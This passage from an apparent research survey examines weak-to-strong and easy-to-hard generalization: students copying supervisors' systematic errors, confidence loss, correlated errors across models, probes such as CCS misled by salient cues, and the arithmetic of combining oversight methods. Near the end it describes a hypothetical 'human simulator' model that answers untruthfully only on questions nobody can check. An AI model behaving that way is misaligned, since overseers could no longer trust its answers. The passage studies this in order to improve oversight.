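For the Llama student on GSM8K, the first change was 80.3 − 75.2, or about 5 points, so the two losses overlap by at least 5 points. That is with the best threshold, but even the worst of the four in the table above gives almost 4 points. For the DeepSeek student on the 500 competition problems, the minimum overlap falls from 4.4 points at the 30% threshold to 0.8 at 50%. In the image experiments of Jeon and colleagues, the minimum overlap is only 0.3 points.

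The filter improves the labels as it removes the hard questions, so this overlap is not evidence of a common cause. But on tasks like these, a developer with a fallible supervisor would overestimate the combined loss by adding the loss from weak labels on all questions to the loss from easy-only training.

The assumption behind the calculation is also doubtful in one case. On the competition problems, students trained on filtered weak labels scored higher than students trained on true labels for all questions (34.4% against 33.2% for Llama). The true and weak labels probably differed in more than correctness. The supervisor wrote its solutions in the style of a chat model, which may have made them easier for the student to learn from than the reference solutions. A fairer ceiling would use solutions in the same style that reach the right answer.

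An experiment that omits the student trained on true labels and filtered questions can't show whether the two losses compound. Suppose a strict filter lowers the accuracy of a student trained on weak labels from 80% to 76%. If the same filter lowers the accuracy of a student trained on true labels by 4 points, the losses add. If that drop is only 1 point, they compound, and if it is 10 points, they overlap. Without the omitted student, all three cases look the same. Studies with this design can therefore find overlap but never compounding, and a collection of them would make the combination look safer than it may be.

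The missing condition would take little extra work to run. The benchmarks already contain true answers for the problems that a filter keeps, so researchers could train one more student on those answers. They would also need to report accuracy separately for the hard problems that the filter removed, because average accuracy over all difficulties can rise when the student improves on easy problems, even if it gets worse at the problems its supervisor could not label.

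## Whether weak supervision fails when the supervisor's errors are easy to imitate

If weak labels do harm because the student learns to predict its supervisor, they should do more harm when the supervisor's mistakes are easier to predict, even if the number of mistakes stays the same. The additive bound gives no reason to expect this, because it depends only on the number of wrong labels. In 2023, Burns and colleagues tested the idea by looking for imitation in their ordinary experiments, then changing the pattern of the mistakes while keeping their number fixed.

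### Imitation in ordinary training

Training rewards a student for matching its supervisor's labels, whether or not they are right. A student that matched them perfectly would repeat every mistake and recover none of the performance gap (a PGR of 0). With unlimited data, one would expect plain training to produce such a student.

In reward modelling, student models much larger than their supervisors often improved at first, then became less accurate well before they had seen all the data. They saw each comparison only once, so memorizing individual labels can't explain the decline. They had apparently learned patterns in their supervisors' mistakes and applied them to new comparisons.

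A developer could limit the damage by stopping training at the best point, but finding that point requires true labels. When Burns and colleagues used true labels to choose it, PGR rose by about 5 percentage points in reward modelling and 15 on language tasks. When they instead stopped where the student best matched held-out weak labels, PGR on language tasks rose by only about 5 points.

Later theoretical work finds similar behaviour in much simpler models. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (Oh, Song and Yun, 2025) analyses a small image network that learns from an even simpler one. When data are plentiful, the student corrects wrong labels early in training, but further training can make it worse. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) finds that under some conditions a student improves on its supervisor only if the number of weak labels is within a certain range,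 while under others more labels help.

Frequent agreement between student and supervisor is another sign of imitation. In the 2023 experiments, the two often agreed noticeably more than the supervisor was correct, which can't happen if their mistakes are unrelated. Suppose each question has two possible answers and the supervisor gets 70% right. A student that was always right would agree with it on 70% of questions. A student that was right 80% of the time, with unrelated mistakes, would agree on 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2, or 62%. If the two agree on 78%, they must both be wrong on at least 8% of all questions, because the supervisor is right on only 70%. Some of these questions may mislead both models, so agreement alone doesn't prove that the student learned the mistakes from the supervisor's labels.

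Larger students agreed less with their supervisors than smaller ones, even though they had more capacity to reproduce the labels. On language tasks, this trend was especially strong for questions the supervisor got wrong. This is compatible with larger students losing more accuracy late in training, since they may fall further from a higher peak and still repeat fewer of the supervisor's mistakes. Burns and colleagues suggest that pretrained models struggle to fit the errors of smaller ones, at least when they have little data to learn them from.

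### Equal accuracy, different mistakes

Burns and colleagues used linear classifiers to control how easily a student could imitate its supervisor. A language model converted science questions into lists of numerical features. The supervisor used only some of the features available to the student, so the student could reproduce the supervisor exactly by ignoring the others.

The student barely improved on this supervisor, and agreed with it far more often than the supervisor was right. But when random errors replaced the supervisor's mistakes at the same rate, the student became much more accurate than its labels. In a third version, Burns and colleagues added random errors to the labels of a supervisor with 300 features. The student averaged out the random errors but kept the systematic ones, so its accuracy came close to what this supervisor had without the added errors.

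Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, derive an exact formula for a simple type of linear student, one that learns as much of its labels as its features can represent and drops the rest. Measured in mean squared error,

improvement over supervisor = the supervisor's error that the student cannot represent − the truth that the student cannot represent

Suppose the supervisor's error is 5, made up of unrelated parts of size 4 and 1, and the student's features miss a part of the truth of size 0.5. If the student can't represent the larger part of the supervisor's error, its own error is 1.5, which is 3.5 lower than the supervisor's. If it can't represent the smaller part, its error is 4.5, only 0.5 lower, even though the supervisor is just as accurate.

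Li and Cai also prove that a developer generally can't tell from unlabelled data alone, however much there is, whether a student will improve on its supervisor. The developer needs some true labels or knowledge of how the supervisor learned. For the mathematicians, getting true labels would mean having someone who doesn't share their mistakes check a few proofs. The formula doesn't cover full training of a language model, which can change the features.

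Burns and colleagues therefore also varied the mistakes on language tasks. They compared a small model's labels with several artificial sets of the same accuracy. In these sets, the wrong labels fell on:

- random questions
- the longest questions
- the shortest questions
- the questions on which a strong model trained on true labels was least confident
- the questions that this strong model answered correctly with the most confidence

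Both the students' performance and the course of their training varied widely between these sets. When the errors were the small model's own, students often improved for a while and then began to copy them. When the errors were on the longest questions, a very easy pattern to learn, students began copying much sooner. When the errors were random, students often kept improving throughout training.

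A developer who knows only that the labels are 80% accurate can't predict how well the student will do. If the mathematicians labeling the proofs make mistakes that follow a simple rule, such as accepting any proof by a famous author, the student may learn that rule before it learns much about proofs.

### The supervisor's answer in the prompt

In the most extreme version, Burns and colleagues added the supervisor's opinion to every question, such as "I think this is correct," and then asked the student what it thought. The student could match every label just by repeating that opinion.

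With plain training, average PGR fell from around 0.2 to 0.002, with an uncertainty of 0.003, although the supervisor and the accuracy of its labels had not changed. The students had previously outperformed their supervisors partly because the supervisors' mistakes were hard to predict, and they stopped doing so once the mistakes became predictable.

Only the ease of imitation changed, so this result supports the shared-cause account of weak labels. It doesn't test the other half of that account, which would require giving students true labels on easy questions and checking whether the added sentence also makes them worse on hard ones.

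Human errors are also harder to imitate than errors revealed by a sentence added to the prompt. A student that simulates the mathematicians has to work out from the proof itself what they would say, so it can't predict their careless slips. The added sentence reveals even the mistakes that would otherwise look random. Human supervision should therefore fall somewhere between random errors, which students can average out, and this experiment, where they copied nearly everything, though the experiment doesn't show where.

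The test questions also came with the supervisor's opinion, so the shortcut was available during the test too. Nobody will have given an opinion on a new two-hundred-page proof, so a student that had only learned to repeat opinions would have none to repeat. A student that had learned to predict the mathematicians could still do so.

A developer can also find and delete a sentence that reveals the label, but deleting text doesn't help when the mathematicians would miss a gap in the proof under any wording.

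### Training that favours the student's own answers

Burns and colleagues tried to discourage imitation with a *confidence loss*, a training objective that lets the student disagree with its labels. For a question x with a yes-or-no answer, let f(x) be the student's probability of "yes" and w(x) the supervisor's. Let s(x) be the student's answer rounded to 1 or 0. CE is cross-entropy, the standard measure of how far a prediction is from its target. The loss is

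CE(f(x), (1 − α) × w(x) + α × s(x))

The second term inside the brackets is the target, a weighted average of the weak label and the student's own rounded answer. If α is 0.75, the weak label is 0.3 and the student's rounded answer is 1, the target is 0.25 × 0.3 + 0.75 × 1, or 0.825. Training on the weak label alone would push the student towards "no", but the confidence loss pushes it towards a more confident "yes".

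The weight α starts at 0 and rises steadily over the first fifth of training, to 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the others. For the largest students, it passes 0.5 after about 13% of training. From then on, the target lies on the same side of 0.5 as the student's rounded answer, so the labels have to steer the student towards the right concept early.

On language tasks, the confidence loss raised median PGR from about 25% to nearly 80% when the smallest supervisor taught the largest student, but it did slightly worse than plain training for smaller students. As intended, students trained with it repeated fewer of the supervisor's mistakes. In a few of the most successful cases, their answers were correct more often than they matched the labels used in training.

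However, the loss strengthens whichever concept the student is already confident in, so it helps only if that concept is the truth. Suppose a famous author writes a flawed proof and the mathematicians give it a 0.9 chance of being correct. If the student judges the proof on its merits and answers "no", the target at full weight is 0.225, and training corrects the mistake. If the student predicts the mathematicians' verdict and answers "yes", the target is 0.975, and training makes the mistake worse.

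The experiment that added the supervisor's opinion to the prompt illustrates this limit. The confidence loss had an average PGR of around 0.8 on the original tasks, but only 0.046 when the prompt included the opinion. This is probably because students learned to repeat the opinion while α was still low, and the loss then made them more confident in doing so. The uncertainty of 0.108 is large, however, and the loss did improve results on several tasks, so early imitation could sometimes be reversed.

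The rounding also assumes that both answers are equally common, because its threshold moves so that exactly half the questions in each batch count as "yes". If only one long proof in ten is correct, this rule would push the student to accept at least four incorrect proofs for every correct one. Burns and colleagues suggest estimating the proportion of "yes" answers from the weak labels in such cases, but this brings back any tendency of the supervisor to accept too many incorrect proofs.

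EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, repeated the language experiments with open models, using Qwen1.5 with 0.5 billion parameters to supervise Llama 3 with 8 billion. PGR was above 0 on all 21 datasets where the models' scores left room for improvement, so the basic effect doesn't depend on OpenAI's models.

The confidence loss had a less clear benefit. It beat plain training on 16 of the 21 datasets, but the difference was not significant in either of two statistical tests (p = 0.135 and p = 0.079). This doesn't contradict the earlier result, because EleutherAI estimates that its two models are much closer in size than the pairs that the loss had helped most.

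EleutherAI also had the student relabel its own training data, trained a fresh copy on the new labels, and repeated this once. The results did not consistently improve. EleutherAI points out that many repetitions might lead the student to learn whatever rule is most salient to it, even one unrelated to the task.

### How alike models' errors have become

A student can repeat its supervisor's mistakes without learning them from the labels, because it may already make the same ones. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured this overlap before training. Their measure is based on how often two models agree, beyond what their accuracies alone would produce:

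similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Two models that each answer 80% of four-option questions correctly would agree on about 65.3% of them by chance. If they actually agree on 80%, the similarity is 0.147/0.347, or about 0.42. The full measure also accounts for the probability each model gives to every option.

Across 12 pairs of models and 15 language tasks, students gained less from weak supervision when they were more similar to their supervisor. The correlation was −0.85 but weakened to −0.35 after controlling for the difference in accuracy between the two models, so much of the raw relationship may reflect that difference. Goel and colleagues caution that they haven't shown that similarity causes the smaller gains, since nobody knows how to make a model less similar to another without harming its abilities.

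Imitation also had some benefits. On questions that the supervisor got right and a student trained on true labels got wrong, the weakly supervised student scored 42%. Some of these correct answers probably came from knowledge that only the supervisor had. On questions that the supervisor got wrong and the student trained on true labels got right, the weakly supervised student scored 72%, so it resisted most of the supervisor's avoidable mistakes but not all.

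More capable models also make more similar mistakes. Goel and colleagues found this trend among 130 language models, even when the models came from different developers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found the same trend in three datasets, the largest covering 349 models. On one set of four-option questions given to 71 models, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. Errors in the answer key could explain part of the trend, because accurate models that give the right answer appear to share a mistake when the key is wrong.

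More recent models show the same pattern. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked models to choose the better of two replies in 400 cases with known answers:

| Models | Average accuracy | Average correlation between errors |
|---|---|---|
| Five small open-weight models | 66% | 0.20 |
| Three Gemini models | 87% | 0.42 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 92% | 0.56 |
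| One leading model paired with one small open-weight model | – | 0.07 |

The last figure, 0.07, is low partly because the models' error rates differ so much. With error rates of 11% and 34%, the correlation can't exceed about 0.49 even if the small model repeats every mistake of the leading one, but 0.07 is still far below that limit. Hossain and colleagues found that the strong correlation among leading models remained after they adjusted for how difficult the small models found each case, but they did not identify its cause.

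Experiments in which a small model supervises a large one may therefore be unusually favourable tests of weak supervision, since the two models share few mistakes. If developers instead use one leading model to label data for another, the labels will contain fewer errors, but the student will already be inclined to make many of the same ones. Asking several leading models to vote would help only where their mistakes differ. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models on 330 mathematics problems and found 17 that every model got wrong, more than twice as many as the correlations between pairs of models would predict.

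These comparisons are all between models, while the shared-cause argument is about people's mistakes. Goel and colleagues cite one early sign that models' errors and people's may converge, a 2021 study in which image classifiers trained on more data made more humanlike errors. But a student model can imitate a mistake without sharing it. A language model could correctly judge a proof when asked directly and still predict that reviewers will accept a famous author's error.

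## Whether training on easy questions fails when another concept is more salient than truth

If the shared-cause position is right, training on correctly labelled easy questions should also fail when a rival concept that fits the labels is more salient than truth. Testing this requires hard questions with known answers and a rival concept that points to the wrong answer on some of them.

*Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) reports the experiment that comes closest to testing this question. It tested easy-to-hard generalization alongside *unsupervised elicitation*, which uses the consistency or confidence of a model's answers, instead of external labels, to draw answers from it.

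### A professor's opinion on a maths problem

The hard task was to judge solutions to GSM8K school mathematics problems. Each prompt contained a problem, one correct and one incorrect solution, and the claim that the first solution was more correct than the other. Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters had to judge the claim at once, without writing out any reasoning. Canavan and colleagues then added one of three cues:

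- The prompt mentioned that a professor had given a certain answer, which matched one of the two solutions.
- One solution had extra exclamation marks, question marks and full stops.
- One solution was in the past or future tense instead of the present.

They chose the solution at random, so the cue carried no information about which one was correct. A method that always followed the professor would score about 50%, the same as guessing.

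Canavan and colleagues trained a probe on the model's activations for easy labelled statements comparing two numbers, then applied it to the mathematics solutions. The easy statements did not mention a professor, and training on them did not reward agreeing with one, whereas the experiment that wrote the supervisor's opinion into the prompt rewarded the student for repeating that opinion.

### How contrast-consistent search works

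For comparison, Canavan and colleagues also trained probes without labels. The best-known method is *contrast-consistent search* (CCS), which Collin Burns, lead author of the 2023 OpenAI paper, and three other researchers introduced in 2022. It has five steps:

1. Ask the model whether a statement is true, and make two copies of the prompt, one ending in "yes" and the other in "no".
2. Run the model on both copies and record its activations at the last token in one layer.
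3. Subtract the average activation of all the "yes" copies from each "yes" copy, and do the same for the "no" copies. Otherwise a probe could separate the copies by their last word alone.
4. Train a probe that turns each activation into a probability, p for the "yes" copy and q for the "no" copy, so as to minimize the loss below.
5. Decide whether a high or a low probability means "true".

The loss for one statement is

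(p − (1 − q))² + min(p, q)²

The first term measures consistency. If "yes" has a 90% chance of being right, "no" should have a 10% chance. The second term measures confidence. Without it, a probe could score perfectly by answering 0.5 every time.

| p ("yes") | q ("no") | Consistency term | Confidence term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
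| 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.49 | 0.64 | 1.13 |

Nothing in this loss refers to truth. *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* (2025) points out that any feature with two values should show the same consistency. If the professor supports a solution, "yes" agrees with the professor and "no" disagrees, so a probe that tracks this agreement can also output 0.9 and 0.1, for a loss of 0.01.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved more generally that for any probe and any other way of labelling the statements, there is a second probe that has the same loss but gives those other labels. The second probe replaces p with 1 − p and q with 1 − q wherever the first probe disagrees with the other labels. The consistency term stays the same because p + q − 1 only changes sign before squaring. The confidence term also stays the same if it treats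 probabilities near 1 like those near 0, as the version in the proof does.

The new probe may be nonlinear, though, and researchers usually use linear probes. The concept a linear probe picks up depends on how the model represents the statements. In experiments, Farquhar and colleagues found that CCS could label statements by whether they agreed with a character's opinion in the prompt, or by the presence of irrelevant words. They concluded that such methods seem to find whatever feature of the activations is most prominent.

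Canavan and colleagues also tested a simpler method, for which this is true almost by definition. It uses principal component analysis (PCA) to find the direction along which the differences between "yes" and "no" activations vary most. For the methods trained without labels, they used true labels in the last step, to decide which end of the direction means "true". This gives those methods a small advantage that a developer would not have on questions nobody can answer.

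### How much accuracy the cues cost

The professor's opinion lowered every method's accuracy compared with the unmodified problems, in most cases by more than 10 percentage points. Most methods stayed within 5 points of their original accuracy when the punctuation was altered, and within 2 points when the tense was altered.

A loss of 10 points can reflect a large change in behaviour. Suppose a method scores 80% without the cue. If adding the cue makes it follow the professor on a third of the problems and judge the rest as before, its accuracy falls to 70%.

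The results were worse on political statements from LIAR, a dataset of statements that the fact-checking website PolitiFact has rated. Each statement had one label for factual accuracy and another for political leaning, and the two were uncorrelated. When the prompt was about whether a statement was left-wing, every method agreed more with the leaning labels, as it should. When the prompt was about whether the statement was factually correct, every method except ensembles of PCA probes still agreed more with the leaning labels. This included the probe trained on number comparisons, although all its training labels were about truth.

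The results were similar on comments from news sites. When the prompt asked whether a comment was sexually explicit, nearly all methods still agreed with the toxicity labels about as much as with the labels for sexually explicit content, or more. The exception this time was bootstrapped prompting, which gives the model example questions with answers it produced in an earlier round. No method avoided the wrong concept on both datasets.

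Training on easy questions did better in a test without a deliberately added cue, where the task was to tell safe sequences of ten computer commands from malicious ones. The probe trained on number comparisons doesn't use the unlabelled training sequences, so it could not be affected when at least 99% of them were safe. It had an 87% chance of ranking a safe sequence above a malicious one with a Llama model of 70 billion parameters, but only 67% with the 8-billion one. No other method exceeded 75% with that imbalance. Part of the probe's success may reflect writing style, because a weaker model had written at least one command in 58% of the safe sequences and none in the malicious ones.

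The methods also gave little warning when a question had no true answer. Canavan and colleagues mixed mathematics solutions with political opinions. A good method should give the opinions scores in the middle of the range. They measured how much of the variation in scores came from the mathematics solutions. This share is 50% if both kinds of question receive the same spread of scores, and approaches 100% if the scores for opinions cluster in the middle. No method trained without labels for the hard task reached 60%, even though some ranked the mathematics solutions well. According to a companion post, *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, bootstrapped prompting ended up classifying all politically liberal answers as correct.

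### Combining easy labels with a search for consistency

A probe trained on easy questions may not transfer to hard ones, while an unsupervised search through the hard questions may find the wrong concept. Canavan and colleagues hoped that the search would find the concepts that matter for the hard task and that the labels on the easy questions would rule out the wrong ones.

They combined the two in two ways. One method trained a single probe on the CCS loss for the hard questions plus an ordinary supervised loss for the easy ones. The other collected 128 or 256 probes and gave more weight to those that did well on the easy questions. With r as the probability that a probe ranks a true easy statement above a false one,

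weight ∝ exp((r − 0.5) / 0.1)

A probe that scores 0.9 on the easy statements gets about 55 times the weight of one that only guesses.

The combinations sometimes did better than other methods but were unreliable. The single probe with both losses still followed political leaning on LIAR and did not separate sexual explicitness from toxicity. Ensembles of PCA probes avoided this problem on LIAR but not on the news comments.

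The labels may have helped only in part because of which easy questions were chosen. These were number comparisons, which don't mention the professor. A probe that responds only to the professor's opinion does no better than chance on them, so the labels nearly rule it out. But a probe that responds to both truth and the professor's opinion can do very well on them, so the labels favour it as strongly as they favour one that responds only to truth.

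A developer who knew about the problem could add number comparisons in which a professor gives the wrong answer. For the proofs, the mathematicians could include short flawed proofs by famous authors and label them correctly. But Canavan and colleagues did not let their methods use information about which cues were present, because a developer working on real tasks may not know which concepts compete with truth.

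### Why the easy-trained probe followed the cue

CCS and PCA may fail through a different mechanism than a probe trained only on number comparisons, even though the failures look alike. CCS and PCA search the hard questions for a prominent feature, so they can pick out the professor's opinion directly. The probe is not trained on those questions, so it can track the professor's opinion only if the direction it learned from the easy statements already responds to such opinions.

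The easy labels may have taught the probe to read what the model is about to answer. The model's answer matches the truth on simple number comparisons, but a professor's opinion could change it on a harder problem. The probe would then have learned the wrong concept, as the shared-cause position predicts.

The model may instead have changed its estimate of what is true. Professors are usually right about school mathematics, so their opinion is good evidence for a model that has to judge a solution without working through it. Even a probe that measured the model's beliefs perfectly would then give the professor's answer. The model would have been misled, but training on easy questions would have worked as intended. Canavan and colleagues favour salience as the explanation, but present it as a hypothesis.

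The political results leave a similar doubt. A language model can usually identify a statement's political leaning from its wording, but it may lack the information to judge whether a claim about a state's budget is accurate. Its predictions could therefore agree more with leaning than with accuracy partly because it lacks that information.

The easy and hard sets differed in subject and format as well as difficulty. These differences alone can't explain the accuracy lost to the professor's opinion, because Canavan and colleagues compared each method with its own performance on the unmodified problems. But the opinion may more easily affect a probe that is only loosely related to mathematical correctness. Training on labelled simple mathematics problems would have been a better test of difficulty alone.

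Canavan and colleagues tested probes and prompts, but not fine-tuned models or any weak-to-strong method. Their results therefore show that labels from an easier task can fail when another concept competes with truth, but not whether models that fail this way also copy a weak supervisor's mistakes.

### Measuring salience in advance

Canavan and colleagues inferred that the professor's opinion was more salient than tense because it did more damage. The explanation is circular unless someone can measure salience separately and predict the damage from it.

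A 2026 LessWrong post, *measuring spurious correlations with feature strength*, describes an attempt to do so. Researchers built training sets in which two features always occurred together. For example, one class contained only Spanish text with computer code, and the other contained only English prose. A classifier could fit the data perfectly by learning either the language or the presence of code. The researchers then tested it on Spanish prose and English code to find out which feature it had learned. Clean labels on easy proofs create the same ambiguity, because the truth and the mathematicians' verdict always coincide.

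The study used 37 features and 1,326 such contests, mostly with a small Qwen model of 1.7 billion parameters. The researchers gave each feature a strength, like a chess rating, so that the difference between two strengths predicts which feature wins and by how much. When they left one pair out, the strengths calculated from all the other pairs correctly predicted the winner in 96.5% of cases for probes and 92.4% for fine-tuned models. This suggests that salience can be measured and used to predict new results, at least within one model and one way of training it.

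Factual accuracy, defined as whether a passage asserted something clearly false, was among the weakest of the 37 features, along with sycophancy. When it competed with a strong feature such as language, classifiers usually learned the strong feature. This was still largely true of a 27-billion-parameter model. The study did not test truth against its most important rival, "what a human would judge to be true".

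A concept's strength for probes was only weakly correlated with its strength for fine-tuned models. A concept that misleads Canavan and colleagues' probes may therefore mislead a fine-tuned student either less or more. Naming the intended feature in the prompt helped fine-tuned models considerably but hardly affected probes that averaged over the passage. Developers who fine-tune a model on easy questions may thus be able to steer it by describing what they want, though the description would have to distinguish truth from human opinion.

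These results are preliminary. An automated research system did much of the work. According to the write-up, the overall story has around an 80% chance of being correct, but it is more likely than not that at least one conclusion is wrong.

### Where truth prevailed

Results for truth were better in the models that Mallen and colleagues trained to answer correctly for Alice and make systematic errors for Bob. They defined easy questions as the easiest quarter of each dataset and hard questions as the hardest quarter. In arithmetic, for example, difficulty depended on the size of the smaller number.

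The best probe recovered an average of 75% of the performance gap when moving from Alice's easy questions to Bob's hard ones, but this average covers very different tasks. The same type of probe recovered 92% for the sentiment of product reviews, 81% for addition and 40% for science questions. For the science questions, Bob accepted any answer that appeared in the accompanying text, a mistake that a careless reader could plausibly make.

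As in the experiments by Canavan and colleagues, the labels on the easy questions were consistent with two concepts. On Alice's questions, the correct answer is also the answer the model will give, so a probe could learn either. On Bob's questions the two differ, and most probes in the middle layers predicted the correct answer.

Unsupervised probes did better when they trained only on Alice's easy questions than when they trained on everything:

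| Probe | Trained on Alice's easy questions | Trained on all questions |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression with labels | 75% | – |
| CCS | 54% | 15% |
| PCA | 54% | 36% |

The full set included Bob's questions, for which the model had to work out both a wrong answer and the right one. This probably gave the unsupervised search another prominent concept to find. Mallen and colleagues conclude that CCS and PCA did not benefit from access to unlabelled hard questions, though that access is the main reason to want an unsupervised method.

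CCS was also sensitive to wording. With Mistral 7B, it recovered 67% when all questions followed one template and nothing when they followed many. The labelled probe recovered 87% and 83%, respectively. Easy labels can therefore make a probe more robust to irrelevant variation, even if they don't protect it from every competing concept.

Several differences may explain why truth did better here than against the professor. The models needed the truth to answer as Alice, and Mallen and colleagues changed them only slightly during training. The probes also trained on easy versions of the same task, such as easy additions before hard ones, rather than on an unrelated set of statements.

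The cue also worked differently. Bob's name appeared in every test prompt. If it shifted all the probe's scores by the same amount, the ranking of true and false statements would not change. The professor supported different solutions in different problems, so any response to the professor changed which solution scored higher.

The choice of layer may matter too. Mallen and colleagues avoided the later layers, while Canavan and colleagues used the layer where CCS performed best on unmodified problems. If that layer already reflected the model's planned answer, a probe there would be more likely to follow the professor. Repeating the professor experiment at every layer, training on easy mathematics problems, would show how much of the difference comes from these choices.

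Mallen and colleagues also point out a case their experiment doesn't cover. Their models answered one way for Alice and another for Bob, and the probes were trained on contexts where the model was truthful. A model might instead use the same untruthful process in every context and give wrong answers only on questions nobody can check. The human simulator is such a model, so it has no truthful context from which a probe could learn.

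### Concepts a model finds without labels

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, show both how badly elicitation can fail without a salient concept and how well it can work with one. Their method searches for a set of labels with a high score:

score = α × mutual predictability − number of contradictions

Mutual predictability measures how confidently the model can infer each label from all the others, so it favours labels that follow a single concept. Counting contradictions excludes trivial solutions, such as marking two conflicting answers to the same question as true. The weight α balances the two terms.

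In one test, the "better" of two poems was always the one that mentioned the sun. The model had no basis for linking this private preference to a poem's quality, and the method did no better than guessing. In another test, the task was to identify which of two blog posts a man had written. The method reached 80% accuracy, as good as training on true labels, while people scored 60%.

The result on blog posts is limited evidence against the shared-cause position. If the model's most salient concept had been "what a person would guess", the method should have done about as badly as people. But language models' training data probably contains little about how people guess a blogger's sex, so that concept may not have been very salient.

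TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, is a harder test because many people have written down the wrong answers. With a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, the method matched training on true labels, and with the 8-billion-parameter model it did moderately worse. So, at least with the larger model, the method did not pick out popular belief instead of truth. However, experts know the correct answers to these questions and have published many corrections, so labels based on what a careful expert would say would match labels based on the truth.

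## What shared failure means for plans that rely on both

The mathematicians can combine the two kinds of generalization in different ways. If they train a model on short proofs, some of them mislabeled, and then use it on long proofs, they need both kinds to work. Alternatively, they could train two models. One would learn from carefully checked short proofs, so it would need only easy-to-hard generalization. The other would learn from their hurried verdicts on long proofs, so it would need only weak-to-strong generalization. If one model failed, they could still use the other.

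For a given risk of each method failing, a shared cause of failure makes one method less useful as a backup for the other, because both tend to fail at once. But it makes a plan that needs both methods more likely to succeed, because there are fewer cases in which only one of them fails and ruins the plan.

### The arithmetic of needing both or either

Suppose, for illustration, that each method has a 20% chance of failing, though nobody has measured these risks. If the failures are independent, both methods work with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, and at least one works with probability 1 − 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.96. If the methods always fail together, both probabilities are 0.80.

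In a mixed case, a shared cause makes both methods fail with probability 0.10. For each method's total risk of failure to stay at 20%, it must also fail independently in one ninth of the remaining cases, because 0.1 + 0.9 × 1/9 = 0.2. Both methods then work with probability 0.9 × (8/9)² ≈ 0.71, and at least one works with probability 0.9 × (1 − (1/9)²) ≈ 0.89.

| | Plan needs both methods | Either method is enough |
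|---|---|---|
| Independent failures | 0.64 | 0.96 |
| Shared cause with probability 0.10 | 0.71 | 0.89 |
| Fully shared cause | 0.80 | 0.80 |

If each method fails with probability f and both fail together with probability j, a plan that needs both succeeds with probability 1 − 2f + j, and a plan that uses one as a backup for the other succeeds with probability 1 − j. If a shared cause raises j while f stays the same, the first plan becomes more likely to succeed and the second becomes less likely to succeed by the same amount.

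In practice, f rarely stays fixed. A developer who discovers that a model's most salient concept is human opinion will probably conclude that each method is riskier than it seemed. If a fully shared cause raises each method's risk of failure from 20% to 36%, the plan that needs both methods has a 0.64 chance of success, the same as with independent 20% risks, and the plan with a backup falls from 0.96 to 0.64.

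The best repair also depends on the plan. In the mixed case, a plan with a backup fails 11% of the time. Removing the shared cause lowers this to about 1%, while halving the separate risks lowers it only to about 10%. For a plan that needs both methods, the two repairs help about equally, lowering the failure rate from 29% to 21% and 20% respectively.

Both methods might fail because of a wrong concept of correctness, or because the training set had too few examples with both easy and hard patterns. The arithmetic would be the same in either case, but the team could remove the second cause by collecting more of these examples.

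Dung and Mai recommend that researchers often favour techniques that fail independently of others, even if they are less reliable. In the mixed case, for example, adding a third method with the same 20% risk and the same shared cause lowers the chance that everything fails from 11.1% to 10.1%. Adding a method that fails 30% of the time for unrelated reasons lowers it to 3.3%.

Dung and Mai see promise in combining AI debate, in which two AI systems argue before a human judge, with representation engineering, which steers a model through its internal activations. They judge that each technique makes up for most of the other's weaknesses, but they list both as vulnerable to dangerous generalization from training, the condition that matters most here.

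The figure of 0.96 also assumes that the developer can tell which method has worked. Suppose the mathematicians can't check a long proof, so they pick a verdict at random whenever the two models disagree. With independent failures, both methods work with probability 0.64 and exactly one works with probability 0.32. Picking at random gives the right verdict in half of those one-method cases, so the total is 0.80, no better than using one method alone. The mathematicians could instead accept a proof only when both models accept it. A flawed proof would then pass only if both models missed the flaw, but the mathematicians would also reject more valid proofs.

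### Plans that researchers have published

*Scalable oversight* means improving the supervision itself, for example by giving people AI assistants that point out errors. In *Combining weak-to-strong generalization with scalable oversight*, Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's alignment team at the time, writes that either approach could solve the problem alone if it worked perfectly, so developers could rely on whichever one succeeds. In practice, he expects them to use both.

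Several of the combinations he lists depend on more than one method working. In one, people split a task into smaller parts until they can't split it further, and a model trained by weak-to-strong generalization judges the smallest parts. If it judges them wrongly, splitting the task correctly doesn't help. In another, people judge debates between AI systems, and a strong model extends their judgements to new debates. If the new debates are harder, this plan also depends on easy-to-hard generalization.

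Leike also suggests using oversight wherever people can supervise and generalization where they can't, such as on tasks where checking the work is no easier than doing it. This leaves no backup on the tasks people can't supervise, where the model must generalize in both ways. Leike calls relying on this a "leap of faith on generalization" and says he is not a fan. He sees other uses for weak-to-strong methods, such as checking models trained in another way.

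Ansh calls the two approaches "orthogonal" because one strengthens the supervisor and the other changes what the student learns from it. Researchers can therefore combine them freely, and Ansh wants them to compare each new method with methods of the other kind. But methods that intervene at different points can still fail for the same reason. In one of Ansh's examples, a person rates two replies from a model after asking the same model to criticize them. If the criticism leaves out the flaws that people usually miss, the ratings will be little better than they would be without it.

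In another of Ansh's proposals, a person and a weak model label data together, and developers add noise to the labels before training a strong model on them. They hope the strong model will learn something more robust than how to simulate the team. The linear-classifier experiments by Burns and colleagues offer little support for this, because students averaged out the added random errors and kept the systematic ones.

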